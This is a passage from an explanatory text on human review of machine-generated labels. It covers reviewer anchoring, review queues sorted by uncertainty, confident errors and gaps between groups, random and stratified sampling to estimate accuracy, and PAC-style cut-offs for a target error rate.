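*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* tested a way to direct reviewers' attention within a single item. An object detector had drawn boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects in street pictures, and 120 people each reviewed 15 pictures, moving or resizing the boxes to fit better. Half saw ordinary boxes. The other half saw boxes with borders coloured from blue to red according to how unsure the detector was about the position, and were told to pay particular attention to red borders but still check the rest.

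Quality was the area that a box shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered. The detector's boxes averaged 86.9%. Reviewers who saw no colours raised this to 88.28%, and those who saw colours raised it to 88.98%. The difference is only 0.7 points, but it made the improvement about 50% larger. With colours, the average time per picture also fell from 26.69 to 24.76 seconds.

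The evidence for better quality is stronger than the evidence for saving time. In a two-sided test that accounted for differences between people, the p-value was 0.030 for the quality gain and 0.086 for the time saving. After adjusting for how good the detector's boxes were to begin with, the quality gain was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.136), but it was significant when the analysis left out the easy pictures (p = 0.040). On easy pictures, the colours made no clear difference to either quality or time.

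With the colours, people edited the doubtful boxes more often than the ones the detector was most confident about, reversing the pattern seen without them. This helps if the detector's confidence is accurate, but people may also take a blue border to mean that a box needs no checking. The paper suggests periodically asking reviewers to check some blue boxes.

### Counting minutes instead of items

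If doubtful items take longer to check, counting items understates the time a queue takes. The earlier queue has 45 errors in its top 100 items, against 15 in a random 100. Suppose an average item takes 20 seconds to check and one near the top of the queue takes 60. Checking the top 100 then takes 100 minutes, and people could find the same 45 errors in that time by checking 300 random items, so the queue saves no time. If the doubtful items took 40 seconds each, people would find the 45 errors in about 67 minutes, while random checks would find only 30 in that time.

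Reviewers find more errors per hour in the queue than in random items only if the queue's error rate is higher by a larger factor than its review time per item. The wildlife pictures meet this condition if reviewers catch every error, because the deferred pictures contained errors about 17 times as often as the whole set but take at most about 10 times as long to review as easy ones.

Estimates of how much reading time an AI saves can depend on how reads are counted. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) calculated the effect of replacing one of two human readers with an AI. Ordinary reads fell by 46.4%, but arbitration reads rose by 60.3%. The study counted each arbitration read as five ordinary ones, which gives a 32.1% saving in reader time. Counting every read equally would have given a saving of 43%.

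Fatigue could also lower reviewers' accuracy, since a queue of doubtful cases removes the easy items that might otherwise give them a rest. The experiments here offer little evidence on this because the online tasks typically took only 20 to 35 minutes. A team can check for fatigue by placing items with known answers throughout the day and comparing reviewers' accuracy on them early and late.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

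For tasks with a few fixed labels, the best-supported remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers answer before they see the machine's label. In the wildlife experiment, accuracy was 60.2% without the machine's label and 57.8% with it. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study followed the machine's verdict whether it was right or wrong. But the wildlife experiment didn't test showing reviewers the label after their first answer, which might help them catch slips or might bring the anchoring back.

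Hiding the output makes less sense when seeing the output saves the reviewer a lot of work, as with boxes or transcriptions. In those cases, a team could show two conflicting outputs, as *Double Triangle Annotation* does. The paper says this reduces anchoring but doesn't test that claim.

The evidence for mixing in items with known answers is less consistent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled images showed the abnormal cells workers were looking for. Workers missed fewer of these images when half of the known items used for feedback were positive than when only 20% were. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also reduced misses. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known targets did not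 improve detection over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn.

All three studies concern rare targets, whereas errors are common at the top of a good queue. If reviewers there change too many right labels, the known items should probably include many whose labels are right, but these experiments didn't test that. Known items also use up reviews. If they make up a tenth of the first 100 reviews in the earlier example, people correct about 4 fewer of the 45 errors.

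Second opinions can correct individual slips, but they require at least one more review per item and work poorly if all the reviewers see the same suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues' 81% to 87% came from majorities of five people, so using five people did not remove the anchoring. All five also agreed on 38% of GPT-4's tags when the form highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% without suggestions. A team would be wrong to take this agreement as a sign of reliable labels.

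Discussion between reviewers doesn't always improve their decisions. When radiologists read mammograms without AI in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, two of them discussed every mammogram that either had flagged. They dropped 13 of the 444 flags, and 11 of those 13 women were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Some of these cancers may not have been visible when the mammograms were taken.

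## Errors left in the unreviewed items, and how to bound them

A *confident error* is a wrong label that the machine gave with high certainty, so a queue that starts with the least certain items puts it near the bottom. In the earlier queue of 1,000 items, the last 300 contain 12 of the machine's 150 errors. A team working from the top must review 700 items before it reaches them. Doubling the number of reviews from 100 to 200 corrects another 30 errors but none of these 12. A team that always works from the top may never learn that its machine makes confident errors.

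### Where confident errors come from

Some confident errors come from misleading cues. If a classifier learned from comments in which swear words nearly always accompanied an insult, it may give a friendly comment containing a swear word a 97% chance of being toxic. Others come from new kinds of data. If people coin an insult after the classifier is trained, the classifier may treat it as an ordinary word and give a comment containing it a 3% chance of being toxic.

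A third source of error is consistent mistakes in the training labels, which Bernhardt and colleagues warned about. Several classifiers can learn the same mistakes. A machine that rates its own certainty can also influence which of its labels people check.

Misleading cues often affect some groups of items more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, examined machines that label only the items they are confident about. Declining the doubtful items generally raised average accuracy, but it could also widen the gap in accuracy between groups, so a good average can hide poor results for one group. The problem was smaller when the machine was equally accurate on all groups before it declined anything. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, links the widening gaps to misleading cues and describes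 the remedy Jones and colleagues proposed, training the machine to do well on its worst group.

The same thing can happen in a review queue. Suppose a classifier mislabels 90 of 900 comments in standard English and 30 of 100 in a dialect. It treats a common dialect word as an insult, so most of its errors on the dialect have high confidence scores. People check the 100 comments with the lowest confidence scores and correct 45 errors in standard English and 3 in the dialect. Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 92.8%, but the error rate falls from 10% to 5% in standard English and only from 30% to 27% in the dialect.

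Reviews can also narrow the gap. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the items that would not be sent for review, but when people review the rest, the items they correct also count toward overall accuracy. If the classifier had been unsure about the dialect and people had corrected 25 errors there, the dialect's error rate would have dropped to 5%. A team can tell whether review is widening or narrowing the gap only by measuring accuracy separately for each group.

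### Eight models that agree where people don't

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested whether image classifiers are unsure about the same images that divide people. They trained eight classifiers from three families and tested them on CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs that Mozannar and Sontag also used, and FER+, a set of 3,572 photographs of faces. Up to ten people labeled each face with one of eight emotions. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, all eight models gave the same label while people were divided. Singh and Pakrashi call this a critical failure, because people would want an expert to look at these images and the models' agreement hides them.

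Division among people is not the same as an error by the machine, though, and the paper's own counts show how different they are.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Models agreed, people divided | 5,044 images | 1,195 images |
| Wrong label among these | 8 (0.2%) | 103 (8.6%) |
| Models and people both divided | 1,391 images | 1,376 images |
| Most models wrong among these | – | 497 (36%) |

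On CIFAR-10H, people who reviewed all 5,044 images would have found 8 errors. A single reviewer would probably have introduced more than 8, since at least one person had already labeled each of these images differently from the others.

The 50.4% also depends on a strict definition: an image counts as divided if even one of the 51 people who labelled it gives a different answer. If every image were perfectly clear and each person made a mistake 2% of the time, 64% of images would still count as divided, the same share the study found. Singh and Pakrashi report that most of the divided CIFAR-10H images are well below the average level of disagreement, which by their formula means no more than two dissenters out of 51.

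FER+ gives more reason for concern. Emotions are harder to read, people disagreed much more, and all eight models shared a wrong label on 103 of the 2,571 images that divided people. A queue sorted by disagreement among these models would put those 103 last. Some of the shared labels may be defensible, because the reference label is the majority of at most ten votes and the majority can be slim. Disagreement among the models was still a useful sign of error. They disagreed on 54% of the 2,571 images, and those contained 83% of the errors.

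The study is stronger evidence on a different question, which is whether a machine's certainty can identify the items people will disagree about. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. People disagreed less about images with an average confidence above 95% than about the rest, but they still disagreed about many of them. A team that needs to know which items have more than one reasonable label should collect several human answers on a random sample, because the machine's certainty won't reliably identify those items.

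### Checking a random sample of the unreviewed items

Suppose a machine labels 1,000 items and people find 30 errors among the 100 it is least certain about. Without any information about the other 900, the machine's accuracy could be anywhere from 7% (if all 900 are wrong) to 97% (if all 900 are right). Choi and colleagues call such limits *identification bounds*. The extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range takes either an assumption or more data. Assuming the same 30% error rate for the whole set would ignore that people checked only the items the machine was least certain about, a problem that statisticians call *verification bias*.

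The simplest way to get more data is to check 100 of the 900 unreviewed items, drawn at random. If people find 2 errors, the best estimate is that 2% of the 900 labels, or 18, are wrong. Adding the 30 errors already found puts the machine's overall error rate at about 4.8% (48 out of 1,000).

With only 2 errors found, that estimate is rough. An exact 95% confidence interval for a sample of 100 from 900 runs from 3 to 60 errors, or 0.3% to 6.7%. People correct the 2 they find, so after all 200 reviews the final set has an estimated 16 errors but could plausibly have as many as 58. The team can reasonably expect joint accuracy of about 98.4% but would be unwise to promise more than about 94%.

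A set can still contain errors when a sample from it has none. If people check n random items from a large set and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the set's error rate is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 100 items therefore supports a claim of "under 3%", and a claim of "under 1%" requires about 300.

These calculations assume that the reviewers are right. As with the 97% machine earlier, reviewers' false alarms inflate the apparent error rate. Wrongly rejecting 2% of right labels would make a true error rate of 2% look like about 4%. Missed errors lower the estimate, and people miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. A second person can quickly check every label the first one rejects, because there are so few. Catching missed errors takes more work, since someone has to reread the labels the first person accepted.

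### Sampling within certainty bands

A team can often get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by dividing the items into bands of certainty and sampling from each one. Choi and colleagues use the standard formula for this:

Estimated accuracy = Σ π_j × a_j

Here π_j is the share of all items that fall in band j, and a_j is the share of correct labels in the random sample from that band. The certainty scores only sort items into bands, so they don't have to be calibrated. If only 70% of the labels in the "90% to 100%" band are correct, the sample from that band will show it. Using bands makes the estimate more precise when accuracy differs between them.

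How many items people check in each band matters a good deal. Suppose people can check 300 items, and 80% of all items are in a high band with 95% accuracy, 15% in a middle band with 80% accuracy, and 5% in a low band with 50% accuracy. Overall accuracy is then 90.5%.

| Allocation | High | Middle | Low | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Random, without bands | about 240 | about 45 | about 15 | 1.7 |
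| Proportional to band size | 240 | 45 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Neyman | 202 | 69 | 29 | 1.5 |

*Neyman allocation* gives each band a number of checks proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its right/wrong labels. It checks more of the doubtful items than proportional allocation does, but still puts two-thirds of the checks in the high band. Equal allocation does worse than ignoring the bands, because it puts a third of the checks in a band with 5% of the items.

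Choi and colleagues tested these allocations in October 2026 on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. GPT-5.5 was right 80.54% of the time. They hid the correct answers, revealed them only for sampled questions, and repeated this 5,000 times. They started with five bands of equal width and merged any with fewer than 25 answers. With 200 labels, the estimate's typical (root-mean-square) error was 4.56 points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation.

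An estimate from 200 labels drawn without bands would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. For the same precision, proportional allocation needs about a fifth fewer labels than sampling without bands, while equal allocation needs nearly three times as many. The Neyman figure uses each band's true accuracy, which a team wouldn't know beforehand. Knowing it reduced the typical error by only 0.05 points, so proportional allocation looks like the sensible default.

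The confidence scores that produced these gains were often far from the models' actual accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated model on MMLU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, all eight models tested were overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy, and the widest gap was 59.6 points. The estimates on MMMU-Pro followed the same pattern as on MMLU-Pro but varied more when the samples were small.

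Choi and colleagues also asked whether a second model could do most of the checking. If the second model accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and accepts a share q of all answers, then

Accuracy = (q − f) / (s − f)

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. If it accepted 65% of some model's answers, that model's accuracy would be (0.65 − 0.402) / (0.844 − 0.402), or about 56%. People still have to label some answers to estimate the two acceptance rates, and any error in those rates carries over into the accuracy estimate. This method needed fewer human labels than plain random checks for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro. Even for those six, the comparison leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the acceptance rates.

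### A cut-off for a target error rate

So far the budget has been fixed, and the random check has measured what is left. Candès and colleagues start from a target error rate instead, with a method called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) labelling:

1. The machine labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty.
2. The user chooses a target error rate, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance of missing it, also 5% in their experiments.
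3. Experts label a random sample drawn from the whole set.
4. For every possible cut-off, the method estimates what share of the whole set would be wrong if the machine's labels below that cut-off stayed unreviewed. It then adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound.
5. The cut-off is the lowest uncertainty at which the upper bound exceeds the target. Experts label every item at or above it.

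Suppose there are 10,000 items, the target is 5%, and experts label a random 400. They find 40 errors, spread over the uncertainty scores as follows. The last column adds 1.645 standard errors to give an approximate 95% upper bound.

| Keep machine labels with uncertainty up to | Sampled items kept | Errors among them | Share of whole set wrong | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 260 | 6 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
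| 0.2 | 320 | 13 | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 360 | 22 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 1.0 | 400 | 40 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

If these are the only cut-offs under consideration, the team keeps the machine's labels for items with uncertainty up to 0.2. Experts then label the remaining fifth of the set, about 2,000 items. Including the 320 sampled items they have already labelled below the cut-off, the total is about 2,320. The estimate suggests that this leaves about 3.3% of labels wrong, well under the target. The team needs that margin because it is working from a sample. A larger sample would shrink the margin but require experts to label more sampled items.

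Testing many cut-offs normally increases the chance that one of them looks safe by luck. This method needs no correction for that, because raising the cut-off can only leave more errors. The true error rate therefore first exceeds the target at a single point, and the method can fail only if the upper bound at that point is too low, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

The guarantee requires random sampling and correct expert labels, but it holds however poor the uncertainty scores are. Poor scores only increase the number of items sent to experts. The simple margin in the table is only approximate in small samples, so Candès and colleagues used a stricter bound for their main results on category labels.

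Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times with a 5% error target. In at least 95% of the runs, the final error was no more than 4.1% for political bias, 4.6% for global warming, 3.8% for misinformation and 4.7% for ImageNet. Experts could skip 60% of the ImageNet photographs but a much smaller share of the texts. A fixed cut-off at 10% uncertainty met the target for political bias and ImageNet but missed it for global warming and misinformation, and a team would have needed a random sample to find that out.

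Better uncertainty scores let experts skip more articles. To label articles for political bias, Candès and colleagues trained a program to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to estimate how uncertain the chosen label was. Experts could then skip about 42% of the articles, compared with 14% using GPT-4o alone and 8% using Claude alone. Training the program requires a small set of articles labeled by experts.

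### HyPAC's two cut-offs

Zeng and colleagues extend this method to HyPAC's three sources of labels, which requires one cut-off between the quick model and the reasoning model and another between the reasoning model and the person. People label a separate random sample, the *calibration set*, to set these cut-offs. The method then discards any pair of cut-offs whose upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target and picks the cheapest remaining pair.

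The reasoning model helped more on some tasks than on others. The table shows the savings in annotation cost relative to having a person label everything, with a 5% target and uncertainty taken from token probabilities.

| Task | Quick model and person | Reasoning model and person | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 49.0% | 40.7% | 49.4% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 70.9% | 67.2% | 78.5% |
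| Logic puzzles (Zebra-Logic) | 43.8% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 62.1% | 75.3% | 86.5% |

These savings leave out the work of calibration. For mathematics, Zeng and colleagues used 300 of the 500 problems to set the cut-offs, asked for a human label on about 90% of them, and measured savings on the other 200. If those roughly 270 labels are counted, the saving over all 500 problems would be about 37% at most instead of 78.5%. Calibration would be a smaller share of a larger project, so with the same calibration set and 10,000 problems, the saving would be about 76%. Zeng and colleagues also count each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest answer either model may write, so a team whose labels cost more or less than that many tokens would get different savings.

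Zeng and colleagues bound the long-run error rate on future items from the same source, whereas PAC labelling, from Candès and colleagues, bounds the errors in one particular set of items. A single batch can therefore exceed Zeng and colleagues' target by chance even if the long-run rate is below it. On the 200 mathematics problems, the error averaged 4.0% over 100 repeats with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so it probably exceeded 5% in a fair number of them. Zeng and colleagues also prove a bound for single batches, but it is very loose for small ones. With 200 items and a 5% target, it guarantees only an error below about 13.7%, with a probability of at least 90%.

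Two details weaken the claim that the guarantee holds for any data and any models. First, the proof assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the quick one at every level of uncertainty. The reasoning model was more accurate overall on all five tasks, but it could still be worse on easy items. Second, the main results use an approximate upper bound, and Zeng and colleagues found that the error occasionally exceeded the target when they used it. Of the stricter bounds they tried, the type that Candès and colleagues used gave the best results.

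### What the guarantees leave out

Neither guarantee covers data that changes after the team has set the cut-off. Zeng and colleagues tested this by setting cut-offs on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applying them to artificially brightened ones. The error stayed between 4.1% and 4.5% with a 5% target, while the saving fell from 41% at the mildest brightening to 21% at the strongest. The classifiers probably became less certain on the brighter photographs, so people checked more of them. That protection disappears if the machine stays confident on the new data, as with the newly coined insult. A team that handles a continuing stream of items therefore needs to keep checking random samples.

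The guarantees also apply to the set as a whole, not to each group in it. A 5% target allows 500 errors in 10,000 labels, which could include every label in a group of 500. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the machine is certain but always wrong on one group, and uncertain but always right on another. Experts would then label nearly all of the second group and find nothing to correct. If the first group were less than 5% of the set, the method could meet its target and still leave every label in that group wrong.

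Candès and colleagues correct for this by recalibrating the uncertainty scores within each group. Experts label a small sample, and the method compares the stated uncertainty with the actual error rate for each group and range of scores. If labels in a group have an average uncertainty of 0.05 but 30% of them are wrong, the method adds 0.25 to their scores, which moves them up the review queue. For political bias, they grouped articles by the news outlet's leaning, and the share that experts could skip rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

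This is one of the few ways to bring confident errors to the top of a queue, but the team has to know which groups to separate. Better scores also don't guarantee a low error rate in each group. To get that guarantee, the team would have to sample each group and set its cut-off separately. With ten groups, it would need about ten times as many sampled labels for the same precision in each.

### Splitting reviews between correction and random checks

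Each random check leaves one fewer review for the top of the queue. In *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied a system that graded recorded answers in a spoken English test. People regraded one sample to correct mistakes and a second, smaller one to estimate the accuracy of the corrected grades. Singla and colleagues did not use the first sample to estimate accuracy because it over-represented grades that were likely to be wrong. A second sample of 200 answers was enough for a stable 95% interval.

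They also improved how answers were chosen for regrading. Each candidate answered six questions, and universities and employers mainly look at the overall grade, so the team favoured answers where a correction would probably change that grade. One model got 66% of overall grades right before any regrading. After people regraded a fifth of the answers, this rose to 82% with the team's method, compared with 73% when they favoured answers likely to be wrong and 72% when they chose at random. The method that scored 73% is a weak baseline because it treated all answers with the same machine grade as equally likely to be wrong. The team's method chose answers by chance, with higher probabilities for the more valuable ones, but did not use those probabilities to estimate accuracy.

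The earlier queue of 1,000 items shows how many fewer errors people correct when they use some of their reviews for a random check. The first hundred items contain 45 errors and the second hundred contain 30, and people now have time for 200 reviews. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. The margin applies to the estimated error rate among the items below the top of the queue.

| From the top | At random from the rest | Errors corrected (expected) | 95% margin on the remaining error rate |
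|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 75 | no estimate |
| 150 | 50 | about 65 | about ±8 points |
| 100 | 100 | about 57 | about ±6 points |

Using fifty checks on random items means correcting about 10 fewer errors, and the resulting estimate of label accuracy is too imprecise for most purposes. For a single batch of this size, a team that only wants better labels would do best to skip the random check. A team that has to state how accurate the final labels are needs the check and can expect to correct fewer errors.

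The trade-off becomes easier with more items, because the precision of a random check depends mainly on how many items people check and very little on the size of the set. A check of 400 items would take 40% of the reviews if people can review 1,000 items, but only 2% if they can review 20,000. A team with many small batches can also pool its checks. Checking 50 items from each of ten batches like the one above would give a margin of about 3 points, provided the machine and the kind of data stay the same.

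It probably makes sense to do more random checks at first and fewer later. An initial sample from the whole set shows how errors are distributed across the certainty scores, which helps the team choose a review score and a cut-off. Smaller checks afterwards can show whether accuracy has changed. Random checks also find errors with high certainty scores. If one is a comment containing a new insult, the team can search for other comments with the same word and correct any mislabelled ones without waiting for the queue to reach them.

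### Dividing checks among several tasks

Some organisations use the same staff to check many different machine tasks, such as coding survey answers, sorting complaints and rating reviews. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide human labels among tasks when the aim is to estimate an average for each one. If the team knows how hard each task is, the best number of labels for task q is proportional to

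√(w_q × A_q / c_q)

where w_q is the task's importance and c_q is the cost of a label. A_q is the task's difficulty, meaning the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of the machine's predictions. If two tasks are equally important and cost the same per label, but one is four times as difficult, it should get twice as many labels. If its labels also cost four times as much, the two tasks should get the same number.

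Teams don't usually know beforehand how hard each task is, so Ye and colleagues estimate the difficulty while people are labelling. After each label, their method updates its estimates and chooses the task where another label could reduce the error most for its cost. It treats tasks with few labels as harder than they have looked so far, because a hard task can look easy after an early run of easy items.

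In simulated data, this allocation matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%. The survey questions ranged in difficulty from 0.024 to 0.239, a factor of ten, but the number of labels each question should get grows with the square root of its difficulty, so the hardest question should get only about three times as many as the easiest. An equal split is therefore a reasonable choice unless the tasks differ a lot in importance, cost and difficulty together.

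The square-root rule applies to estimation, where each extra label on a task improves the estimate by less than the one before. For correction, a team should instead compare individual items across tasks and check those with the largest expected saving per minute. To compare them, the team needs to use the error rates from each task's random checks to put the machines' certainty scores on a common scale, because 80% certainty from one machine may mean fewer errors than 80% from another.
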